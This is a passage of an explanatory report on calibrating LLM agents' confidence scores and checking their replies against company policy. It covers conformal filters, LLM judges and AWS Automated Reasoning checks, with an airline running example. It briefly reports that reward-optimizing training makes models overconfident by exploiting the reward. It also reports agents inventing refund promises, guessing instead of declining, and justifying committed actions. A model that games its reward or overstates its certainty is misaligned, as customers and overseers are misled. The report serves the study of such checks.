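| Score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. The AUC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones make 2,244 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 672 pairs and the scores tie in 1,140, so the AUC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55.

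Relabeling every 90% as 70% reduces the ECE to zero, but the AUC is still 0.55 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. If the airline held back the 40 answers with the lower score, it would stop 16 of the 34 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. Giving all 100 answers a score of 66% would be even less useful, because the scores would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

This happens with real models too. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports one recalibrated score for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions that had an ECE of 0.013 and an AUC of 0.495. The score was almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check.

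Poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor ranking, because changing the score values can correct it. If every right answer in the airline's example scored 30% and every wrong one scored 20%, the ECE would be terrible, at 0.53, but the AUC would be 1. New values could fix the ECE, but they can't improve a poor ranking if they keep the scores in the same order.

Both faults raise the Brier score, which is the average of (c − Y)², so lower is better. The airline's original scores have a Brier score of 0.246 and the relabelled ones 0.222. Giving every answer 66% would achieve 0.224, so by this measure the relabelled two-level score is barely more useful than a constant.

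Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with experiments, that the number and placement of the bins used to calculate ECE can change which method looks best. Small samples also inflate ECE. If a bin holds ten answers scored 50%, even a perfectly calibrated score will show an average gap of about 0.12 between confidence and accuracy by chance.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose the airline has 40 answers with a score of 60%. Twenty are about baggage and all of them are right, while the other 20 are about refunds and only four are right. The bin's overall accuracy is 60%, so its gap is zero, but only 20% of the refund answers are right. A company should compute calibration separately for topics where mistakes are expensive.

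### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which works even with a closed model that doesn't expose its probabilities. Researchers call this score verbal confidence. In a related method, P(True), you ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. Two models had a better Brier score than the human tester. Several others had reasonable accuracy but a worse Brier score than calibrated random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will improve calibration.

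Question difficulty also affects calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A company that tests its agent on easy questions could conclude that the agent's confidence scores are too low and raise them, making the agent even more overconfident when customers ask hard questions.

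Verbal confidence may also fail to rank a model's answers at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six frontier models judging an author's age.

For five of the six models, stated confidence was no higher, or was even lower, on right answers than on wrong ones. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the score depended more on which model answered than on whether the answer was right. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, but a company can easily run the same comparison on its own agent's answers.

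A model's confidence can drift during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed mainly with the number of turns. In the same dialogues, P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

### Passages that make a model too sure

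In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models were poorly calibrated even when they could check their answers against retrieved documents. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, gave them three Wikipedia passages per question, and asked for an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. The average ECE ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method, and the average AUC was between 0.55 and 0.68.

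Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test of what the passages contributed, using two of the models and two of the question sets. The models got either one passage with the correct answer, or that passage plus two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful in a particular way.

- When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, confidence stayed about the same but calibration became much worse. The models picked one side of the conflict and were as sure of it as if there had been no conflict.
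- When the extra passages were irrelevant, or on topic but without the answer, the models' average confidence rose. Calibration became worse here too, though less than with contradictions.

For the airline, the second result means that a search tool set to return more passages could raise the agent's confidence without giving it more evidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) similarly reports that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, systematically caused overconfidence in agents.

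To fix this, Liu and colleagues train the models on about 2,000 examples that follow three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should also answer from memory.

With this training, Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266, and its AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.751. The other three models' average ECE also fell, to between 0.264 and 0.344. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ECE above 0.25 counts as unsatisfactory, and all four trained models were still above that level in the main test.

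The rules also reward correct answers that the context doesn't support. Suppose one passage gives the airline's customers 24 hours to cancel and another gives them 48. A model trained this way would answer from what it learned about airlines in general. If the answer is right, a confident response counts as a success, even though the context doesn't settle the question. That may be reasonable for trivia, where a passage is one more piece of evidence. But an airline would want the agent to report the conflict or ask a colleague, because only the airline can decide which rule applies.

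### When the context can't answer the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates questions that the retrieved context can answer from those it can't. It defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information for a definitive, plausible answer. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and a context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

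Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled each case after matching human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

The leading models of 2024 correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models had learned most of these answers in training. In other cases a model could guess, for example on a yes-or-no question, or fill in one missing fact from its training. A calibrated correctness score for answers to these questions would average around 50%, while a support score should be close to zero for most of them.

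The models also declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them without it and 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval gave the models more of the answers. But when the context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, so labeling the context as sufficient doesn't show that a particular answer is supported.

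Declining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore throw away many correct answers. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the language model's confidence in its answer and the sufficiency label. At some levels of coverage (the share of questions answered), this raised accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% for Gemma 27B and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique. The method aims for correct answers rather than supported ones, so a company that wants only supported answers has more reason to decline when the context is insufficient.

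### Training that rewards guessing

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests also trains it to guess. If a wrong answer loses one point instead, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

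The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* works in this second way. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If a model with a 59% rate gets 70 of 100 questions right, it gives about 18 wrong answers, not 59, and the other 12 are incomplete or declined.

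Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Two Gemini 4 models had a rate of only 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose again for GPT-6.2 Astra. These differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

The benchmark supplies no documents, so it measures what a model does when it cannot recall the answer. A model that often guesses from memory may still follow a refund rule in its prompt, and one that often declines to answer may decline less once it has passages to read, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the tests by Joren and colleagues.

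Preference training is another likely cause of overconfidence. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people or another model rate highly. Xie and colleagues (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while methods that optimize a reward cause overconfidence because the model learns to exploit the reward. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, also cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

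The reward seems to matter more than the training method. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes using GRPO, which Xie and colleagues associate with overconfidence, to train a model to state its confidence accurately. The trained model's ECE was 0.036. Without this training, asking a model to evaluate its own answers with P(True) lowered the ECE only from 0.357 to 0.340.

A developer can encourage a model to state its confidence accurately by using the Brier score as a penalty. If the model is right with probability p and states a confidence of c, its expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c = p. If the developer rewards only correct answers, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward and can take any value.

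### From test data to live traffic

A score that is calibrated on test data can be badly wrong for real customers. If a verifier's flags were right 64% of the time in testing, a developer might label each one "64% likely to be unsupported". That label is too high if unsupported answers are rarer in live traffic. In the earlier example, the share of flags that were right fell from 64% to about 14%.

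Calibration can also change when the questions get harder, when the airline rewrites its fare rules, or when a vendor updates the model behind the agent. The scores may stay the same through any of these changes, so a dashboard of average confidence could look normal while the answers get worse.

Agents also take many steps, and Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated scores for the steps don't determine a calibrated score for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and all ten must succeed. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 60%, but that is correct only if the failures are independent. If the steps always fail or succeed together, for example because they all use the same booking reference, which may be misread, the chance of success is 95%. If no two steps ever fail on the same run, it is 50%. Multiplying the scores of single claims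 to get a score for an answer has the same problem.

They also tested four models on agent tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in longer runs.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate with all three methods tested. The researchers suggest that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. They found the scores useful for ranking, but the scores need recalibration before they can be used as probabilities.

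### Recalibrating a score

To recalibrate a score, a company collects a sample of its agent's answers with their raw scores, has people label whether each answer was right or supported, and fits a function that turns raw scores into observed frequencies. It should then check the function on answers not used in the fitting.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T. It converts the score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 60% becomes 55%. Values of T above 1 pull every score towards 50%, which helps if a model is overconfident in much the same way at every level of confidence.

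In the airline's example, T alone can't correct both groups of scores. Lowering 90% to 70% takes a T of about 2.6, which also lowers the 60% score, which was already accurate, to 54%. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it can fit both groups. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any function that never decreases. Here it would replace 90% with 70% and leave 60% unchanged. It needs more labelled answers, because with only a few it will also fit random variation.

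A more flexible calibration method doesn't always work better. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, temperature scaling lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.386 to 0.154, while the more flexible Platt scaling lowered it only to 0.363. The AUC was 0.794 before calibration and after either method.

These methods assume that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of being right. If the score reverses direction when the documents change, as several internal signals did in the tests by Singh and colleagues, the fitted function will give wrong answers the highest scores. The methods also assume that new answers resemble the labelled ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, fitted Platt scaling on the first 30% of each dataset and used the calibrated scores to choose hedging phrases.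 If an airline fitted the function on trivia questions, "probably" might not indicate the same chance of being right in its replies about refunds.

A company should therefore label answers from its own traffic. With 100 labelled answers scored around 80%, it can estimate the share that are actually good to within about eight percentage points. The sample has to include answers that the check blocked, because otherwise the company can't tell how often the check blocks good ones. The company needs a new sample after a change to the model, the prompts or the documents.

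### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use labelled data to set a score cut-off with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the scores are not calibrated. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces their use on language models' claims to Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024. The method removes low-scoring claims from an answer.

Suppose the airline wants at least 95% of its filtered answers to contain no unsupported claims, and has 99 labelled answers. Each answer is split into claims, and each claim has a support score.

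1. For each answer, find the highest score that any of its unsupported claims received. If all its claims are supported, count this as minus infinity.
2. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Take the number in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95 as the cut-off. In general, with n answers and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

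The guarantee follows from how the answers' numbers rank. Suppose that the 99 old answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. When the first step is run on the new answer, the resulting number is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the filter removes every unsupported claim. With fewer than 19 labelled answers, no finite cut-off can guarantee 95%, so the method removes everything.

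The filtered answer is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of containing no unsupported claim, averaged over random draws of the labelled answers and the new one. The chance can be lower for a particular answer or kind of question. If a tenth of the airline's questions were about refunds, and 40% of the refund answers but only 1% of the others contained an unsupported claim, the overall error rate would still be just under 5%.

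An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for agents that decide for themselves when to search again. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly splitting them into 30 for setting the cut-off and 30 for testing. These are the results for a 95% target:

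| Model | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 94.6% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, which is better than the target. But 83 of every 100 were empty, about 15 were fully supported, and about two still contained an unsupported claim. Of the answers that weren't empty, 89% were fully supported, a figure the guarantee doesn't cover. Without the filter, 65 of every 100 answers were fully supported.

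The scores probably explain many of the empty answers. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by its similarity to a passage and that passage's similarity to the search query. "You have 48 hours to cancel" is very similar to a passage that gives 24 hours, so an unsupported claim can score highly and raise the cut-off for every other claim. The labels for support came from the same model family that wrote the answers, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model's judgment, including its mistakes.

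Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new answers differ from the labelled ones. When they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

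One study found that better scores don't require a large model. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole document matched or beat the prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. With the prompted models, asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several responses helped.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests its conformal method on the assumption that the search has already found enough material to answer the question. It warns that the method has no basis if the search fails, and that raising a threshold can't fix an unreliable scorer.

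Conformal guarantees can also apply to the search. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses one to select passages that have a high chance of coming from the correct source, then checks the answer with a separate classifier. Such a guarantee could ensure that the airline's agent usually reads the right fare rules, but after reading them the agent could still promise a refund within five days.

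## Checking what an agent says against a company policy

A support check can't catch a promise that matches outdated rules, so a company also needs to check its agent's wording against the current policy. The simplest rule checks look for forbidden words, while the most elaborate translate the policy into formal logic and test each of the agent's statements against it.

### Word lists and denied topics

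A word filter blocks any reply that contains a listed word or phrase. The filter described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* matches exact text and holds up to 10,000 items of up to three words each. If the airline lists "full refund", the filter blocks the agent's false promise, but it also blocks the correct statement that customers can cancel for a full refund within 24 hours. It also misses the false promise if the agent words it as "you'll get all your money back".

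Developers can cover more variants with a regular expression, which describes a pattern instead of a fixed phrase. A pattern made up of "within", a number and "days" would catch the agent's invented payment time whatever the number, but would miss "by Friday". Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, write that such rules give the same result every time and are nearly free to run, but miss anything that doesn't literally match their patterns. The rules suit policies about the words themselves, such as a ban on naming a competitor.

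A denied topic blocks a whole subject. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a developer describes the topic in up to 200 characters and can add five sample phrases. The airline could use one to keep its agent from discussing an unannounced sale, however the agent words it. But the filter detects only the theme, so it can't distinguish a correct statement about refunds from a false one. AWS also tells developers not to put exceptions in a definition, and the airline's refund rule consists mostly of exceptions.

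### Scripted dialogue flows

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets developers script parts of a conversation. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, introduced it with a language called Colang, in which developers write flows such as "if the customer asks about a refund, look up the booking, then explain the result". The software handles each message in three steps:

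1. A language model reduces the customer's message to a short standard form, such as "ask about refund". To guide it, the software adds the five most similar examples from the developers' own list to the prompt.
2. If a flow covers that form, the software takes the next step from the flow. If none does, the language model chooses the next step, with the five most relevant flows as examples.
3. If the next step is a reply, the language model writes it.

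A flow can force the agent to look up a booking before it discusses a refund. The flow has no effect if the model misreads the message in the first step, and questions the developers didn't foresee go back to the model. The model also writes the reply, so it can follow the script and still get the refund rule wrong. Developers can add a check on the finished reply. In an example from NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, a flow scores the answer and, if the score is below 0.5, replaces it with a message that the answer is unknown.

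Rebedea and colleagues tested a prompted model as a fact-checker, and it was right about 80% of the time when half the answers were deliberate near misses. Their three steps took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a single call to the model. They advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety rules.

### Giving a judge the policy text

A company can also put its policy in the prompt of an LLM judge and ask whether a reply complies. The judge can recognize paraphrases and apply exceptions, but its verdict on the same reply can change from one run to the next. Mazza and Levi, of the AI company Plurai, ran two reasoning models five times on the same inputs. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. The models had to decide which items on a screen a user was referring to. This takes several decisions per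 input, so a single yes-or-no verdict would probably change less often. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests judges on 318 airline, healthcare and insurance dialogues with planted violations, averages each judge's results over four runs to reduce this randomness.

A judge whose verdicts vary on the same input is hard to use as a rule check. If two customers asked the same question and the agent drafted the same reply to both, the judge could pass one reply and flag the other. An auditor who reran the check might not get the original verdict.

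Judges can also misapply rules that interact. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) gave four open models an airline's baggage policy in the prompt and asked them to calculate what passengers owed. The best model got 38% of the totals exactly right, and none of the other three got more than 7%.

### Leaving the rules to a program

Nair and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the policy into a logic program once. For each question, the smaller model extracted only the facts, such as the number and weight of the bags, and a solver applied the rules to calculate the result. Three of the models now got between 94% and 100% of the baggage totals right, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, got 61%. Rewording the questions made little difference. The method also used about a tenth as many tokens, because the model no longer had to read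 the policy each time.

On income tax, the logic method was 31% accurate with all four models, compared with at most 10% when the policy was in the prompt. The models differ greatly in size, so the identical figure suggests that most of the errors were in the logic program, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps. On workplace rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, logic had no advantage, and both methods scored between 93% and 97%. Once a model has classified someone as under the influence, a solver has nothing left to work out. Logic is therefore a good fit for the airline's 24-hour limit but not for a rule that agents must be courteous.

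Mazza and Levi use ordinary code instead of logic. In their system, SCOPE, a strong model turns the policy into a program that sends narrow questions to a small model and combines the answers. One of their policies requires an agent to escalate a conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A program can have the small model check whether each message repeats the problem, then count the repeats. On this policy, the small model GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% of the time with the policy in its prompt and 82% with SCOPE. Two open models that ran SCOPE programs on the screen-item task changed their answers on only 5% to 7% of the inputs. But a strong model labelled many of the examples used to improve each program, so the programs can reproduce that model's misreadings of the policy.

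A program with explicit rules can also block too much. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact and a logic program applies the policy. The system complied with fewer unsafe requests than an LLM judge (0.5% versus 6.0%) but refused more harmless ones (14.4% versus 5.2%).

### How Amazon turns a policy into rules

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which translates a company's policy into a formal language, then translates each answer into the same language. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025).

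The software first splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express as logic, and writes variables and rules for them. If these contain an error such as bad syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again. The software then merges the variables and rules from all the passages into a "policy model", combining variables with similar meanings and dropping duplicate rules.

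A variable can be true or false, a number, or one of a fixed list of values. For the airline's non-refundable tickets, the policy model could have three variables: *hours since booking*, *airline cancelled* and *refund due*. It could have three rules:

1. If *hours since booking* is at most 24, *refund due* is true.
2. If *hours since booking* is more than 24 and *airline cancelled* is false, *refund due* is false.
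3. If *airline cancelled* is true, *refund due* is true.

Even this short policy requires interpretation. The airline wrote that after 24 hours a refund is due "only if" it cancels the flight. Strictly, that wording gives the second rule but not the third, although the airline presumably meant both.

Each variable also has a description in ordinary language. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translating answers accurately. If the description of *hours since booking* doesn't include an instruction to convert days into hours, the model may not translate "three days ago" correctly.

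People can then vet the policy model. ARc reports contradictory rules and unused variables. It also displays the rules in plain English, using fixed templates so that a language model can't distort them. Users can write test questions with expected results, or have the software generate test cases from the rules. AWS also provides a "fidelity report", which links every rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover.

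### From an answer to a finding

To check an answer, ARc uses language models to translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. For the answer "You booked three days ago and your flight is operating, but you can still cancel for a full refund", the premises are that *hours since booking* is 72 and *airline cancelled* is false. The conclusion is that *refund due* is true.

Several models (three in the tests) translate the same text independently. A translation's confidence score is the share of models whose translations imply that its conclusion follows from its premises. A model's translation doesn't count if it rules out those premises, since it would then support any conclusion. If two models translate the answer as granting the refund and one as denying it, the two translations score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc accepts a translation only if all three models agree. The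 score measures agreement about what the answer means, so it isn't a calibrated probability that the answer is right.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions, then checks the accepted translation. To test whether a conclusion must be true, ARc uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the rules and premises but make the conclusion false. If there are none, the conclusion follows. In the airline's case, the solver would find no values that satisfy the rules and premises and make the conclusion true, because the second rule forces *refund due* to be false.

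| Finding | Meaning | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true, given the rules and premises | "You booked two hours ago, so you can cancel for a full refund." |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "You booked three days ago and we're flying, but you can cancel for a full refund." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You can cancel for a full refund", with no booking time given |
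| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or one another | The customer writes that she booked an hour ago and also that she booked last week |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the models agree on a translation | "You have a day to change your mind", which could mean a day after booking or a day before departure |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The lounge has showers." |

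Text that exceeds the size limits gets a TooComplex finding. Valid and Invalid findings also include the rules that determine the result, so someone else could rerun the proof. A Satisfiable finding gives the developer one set of values that makes the conclusion true and another that makes it false.

ARc can use only the text it receives, and a customer who asks for a refund may not mention when she booked. If the application sends only the conversation, ARc should return Satisfiable for the refund promise, but adding the booking record should change the result to Invalid.

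### A park admission with a hidden saving

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the solver with an invented park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five.
- Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
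- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she pays before tax | $32.50 | $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, or $32.125 |
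| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits she can pay the admission and have six cents left. Using five or ten credits would cost her more than using none, and 20 would exceed the limit of half the admission.

ARc's solver finds both cases and returns Satisfiable because the policy model does not fix the number of credits. In everyday terms the chatbot's answer is wrong, since the visitor can get in if she buys the right number of credits. Either finding would keep the answer from being approved.

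Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. They assumed that credits couldn't help because using them lowers the discount, and never calculated the price with credits. Newer models might well do the calculation, but a solver's check doesn't depend on whether a model does it.

### Exceptions in another section

Real policies are longer and messier than the park's. Bayless and colleagues also formalized Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a general rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The language model turned both passages into rules but didn't add the exception to the first one:

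1. If the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, no refund is due.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

Each rule matches its own passage, but the two contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. When ARc checked a test answer that correctly described such a passenger as eligible, it returned Impossible and listed the two rules. Somebody has to exclude the exceptions from the first rule before ARc can approve any answer about these passengers, even a correct one.

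Other problems were in the policy itself. Ryanair's policy says passengers may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether that applies to those who waited and then flew, so only the airline can settle the question.

Vetting the Ryanair model took several hours of work. Bayless and colleagues then tested the original and vetted versions on 62 statements, 44 of them valid. ARc approved 11 valid statements and wrongly approved two others before vetting, compared with 20 valid statements and no wrong approvals afterwards. They report this as a rise in "soundness" from 96.8% to 100%, but the rise reflects only two fewer mistakes on a single policy, and about two-thirds of the tests may have been used during the vetting. Because only 18 of the statements weren't valid, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The increase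 in correct approvals is better evidence that vetting helped, though ARc still failed to approve 24 of the 44 valid statements.

### What 99% soundness measures

The main claim in the paper is that ARc achieves over 99% soundness. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. Bayless and colleagues define soundness differently, as the share of all samples that are not wrong approvals:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all samples).

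A checker that rejected everything would score 100%.

The test of ARc used 522 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, 349 of them valid. Most of the others were valid pairs that had been altered, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the claim. The counts add up to 1,566 decisions, or three for each example. Nobody vetted the policy models. In this table, "unanimous judges" means three LLM judges that all had to approve an answer.

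| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 213 | 21 | 9.0% | 20.3% | 98.7% |
| ARc, one translation | 332 | 22 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| Unanimous judges | 304 | 26 | 7.9% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
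| One judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 560 | 81 | 12.6% | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 100% |

ARc made half as many wrong approvals as the unanimous judges, but also about half as many right ones. Of the answers it approved, 7.4% were wrong, compared with 7.9% for the judges. If a company kept the judges and threw out half their approvals at random, about 152 right approvals and 13 wrong ones would remain, and soundness would also be 99.2%.

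Requiring three translations to agree removed nine wrong approvals and 169 right ones. The remaining approvals were slightly less reliable than before, so in this test the extra translations mainly made ARc approve less often. With a single translation, ARc gave more right approvals and fewer wrong ones than the unanimous judges. This comparison is stronger evidence for the method than its soundness score.

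Formal rules may help even without a solver. When the unanimous judges read ARc's rules instead of the policy document, 259 of their approvals were right and 18 (6.5%) were wrong.

Bayless and colleagues defend the low approval rate as a deliberate choice. They argue that in a regulated industry a false approval is far worse than a false rejection, because a model can revise a rejected answer or a person can take over. This is reasonable for a bank with staff to handle rejected answers. But they also write that the key concern is whether the answers the guardrail reports as valid really are valid. The measure of that is the share of approvals that are wrong, not soundness.

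A third of the test answers were bad, which is a larger share than in most real traffic, so fewer of the approvals there would be wrong. Suppose a tenth of an agent's answers are bad, and each method approves valid and bad answers at the same rates as in the test. Out of 1,000 answers, ARc would approve about 140 valid ones and two or three bad ones, while the judges would approve about 261 valid ones and five bad ones. Just under 2% of the approvals would be wrong with either method. With ARc, about 860 answers would still need to be revised or passed to a person, compared with about 730 with the judges.

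### The 2026 version and Amazon's advertising

An, Bayless and colleagues published a later version of the paper, under the same title, at a 2026 conference on computer-aided verification. They used a slightly larger dataset and newer judges.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,566 | 1,689 |
| ARc's soundness | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| ARc's right and wrong approvals | 163 and 13 (7.4% wrong) | 169 and 10 (5.6% wrong) |
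| Valid answers ARc approved | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| ARc with one translation | 332 and 22 (6.2% wrong) | 317 and 27 (7.8% wrong) |
| Unanimous judges | 304 and 26 (7.9% wrong) | 366 and 30 (7.6% wrong) |

In the new figures, redundant translation makes ARc's approvals more reliable instead of less. Its lead over the judges is also larger, at two percentage points, but this could still be due to chance because there were only ten wrong approvals. ARc with a single translation no longer beats the judges.

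The later version also includes LINC, an older system that translates text into logic. LINC had the highest soundness, 99.9%, with 75 correct approvals and one wrong one. It failed to process 696 of the 1,689 samples, and those failures count in its favour under this measure. An and colleagues concede that soundness "rewards abstention" and should be read together with the share of valid answers approved. They chose soundness over precision because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. They also acknowledge that their altered examples may not resemble the mistakes models make in practice, a problem that inflated several scores for detectors based on models' internal activity.

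Amazon's advertising is less careful. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the first paper, ARc's accuracy by the ordinary definition was 42.7%, and it detected 15.6% of the correct responses. The announcement came three months before the paper, and its figure may come from other tests, but a buyer would be unlikely to guess from it that most correct answers could fail the check.

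### Errors in translation

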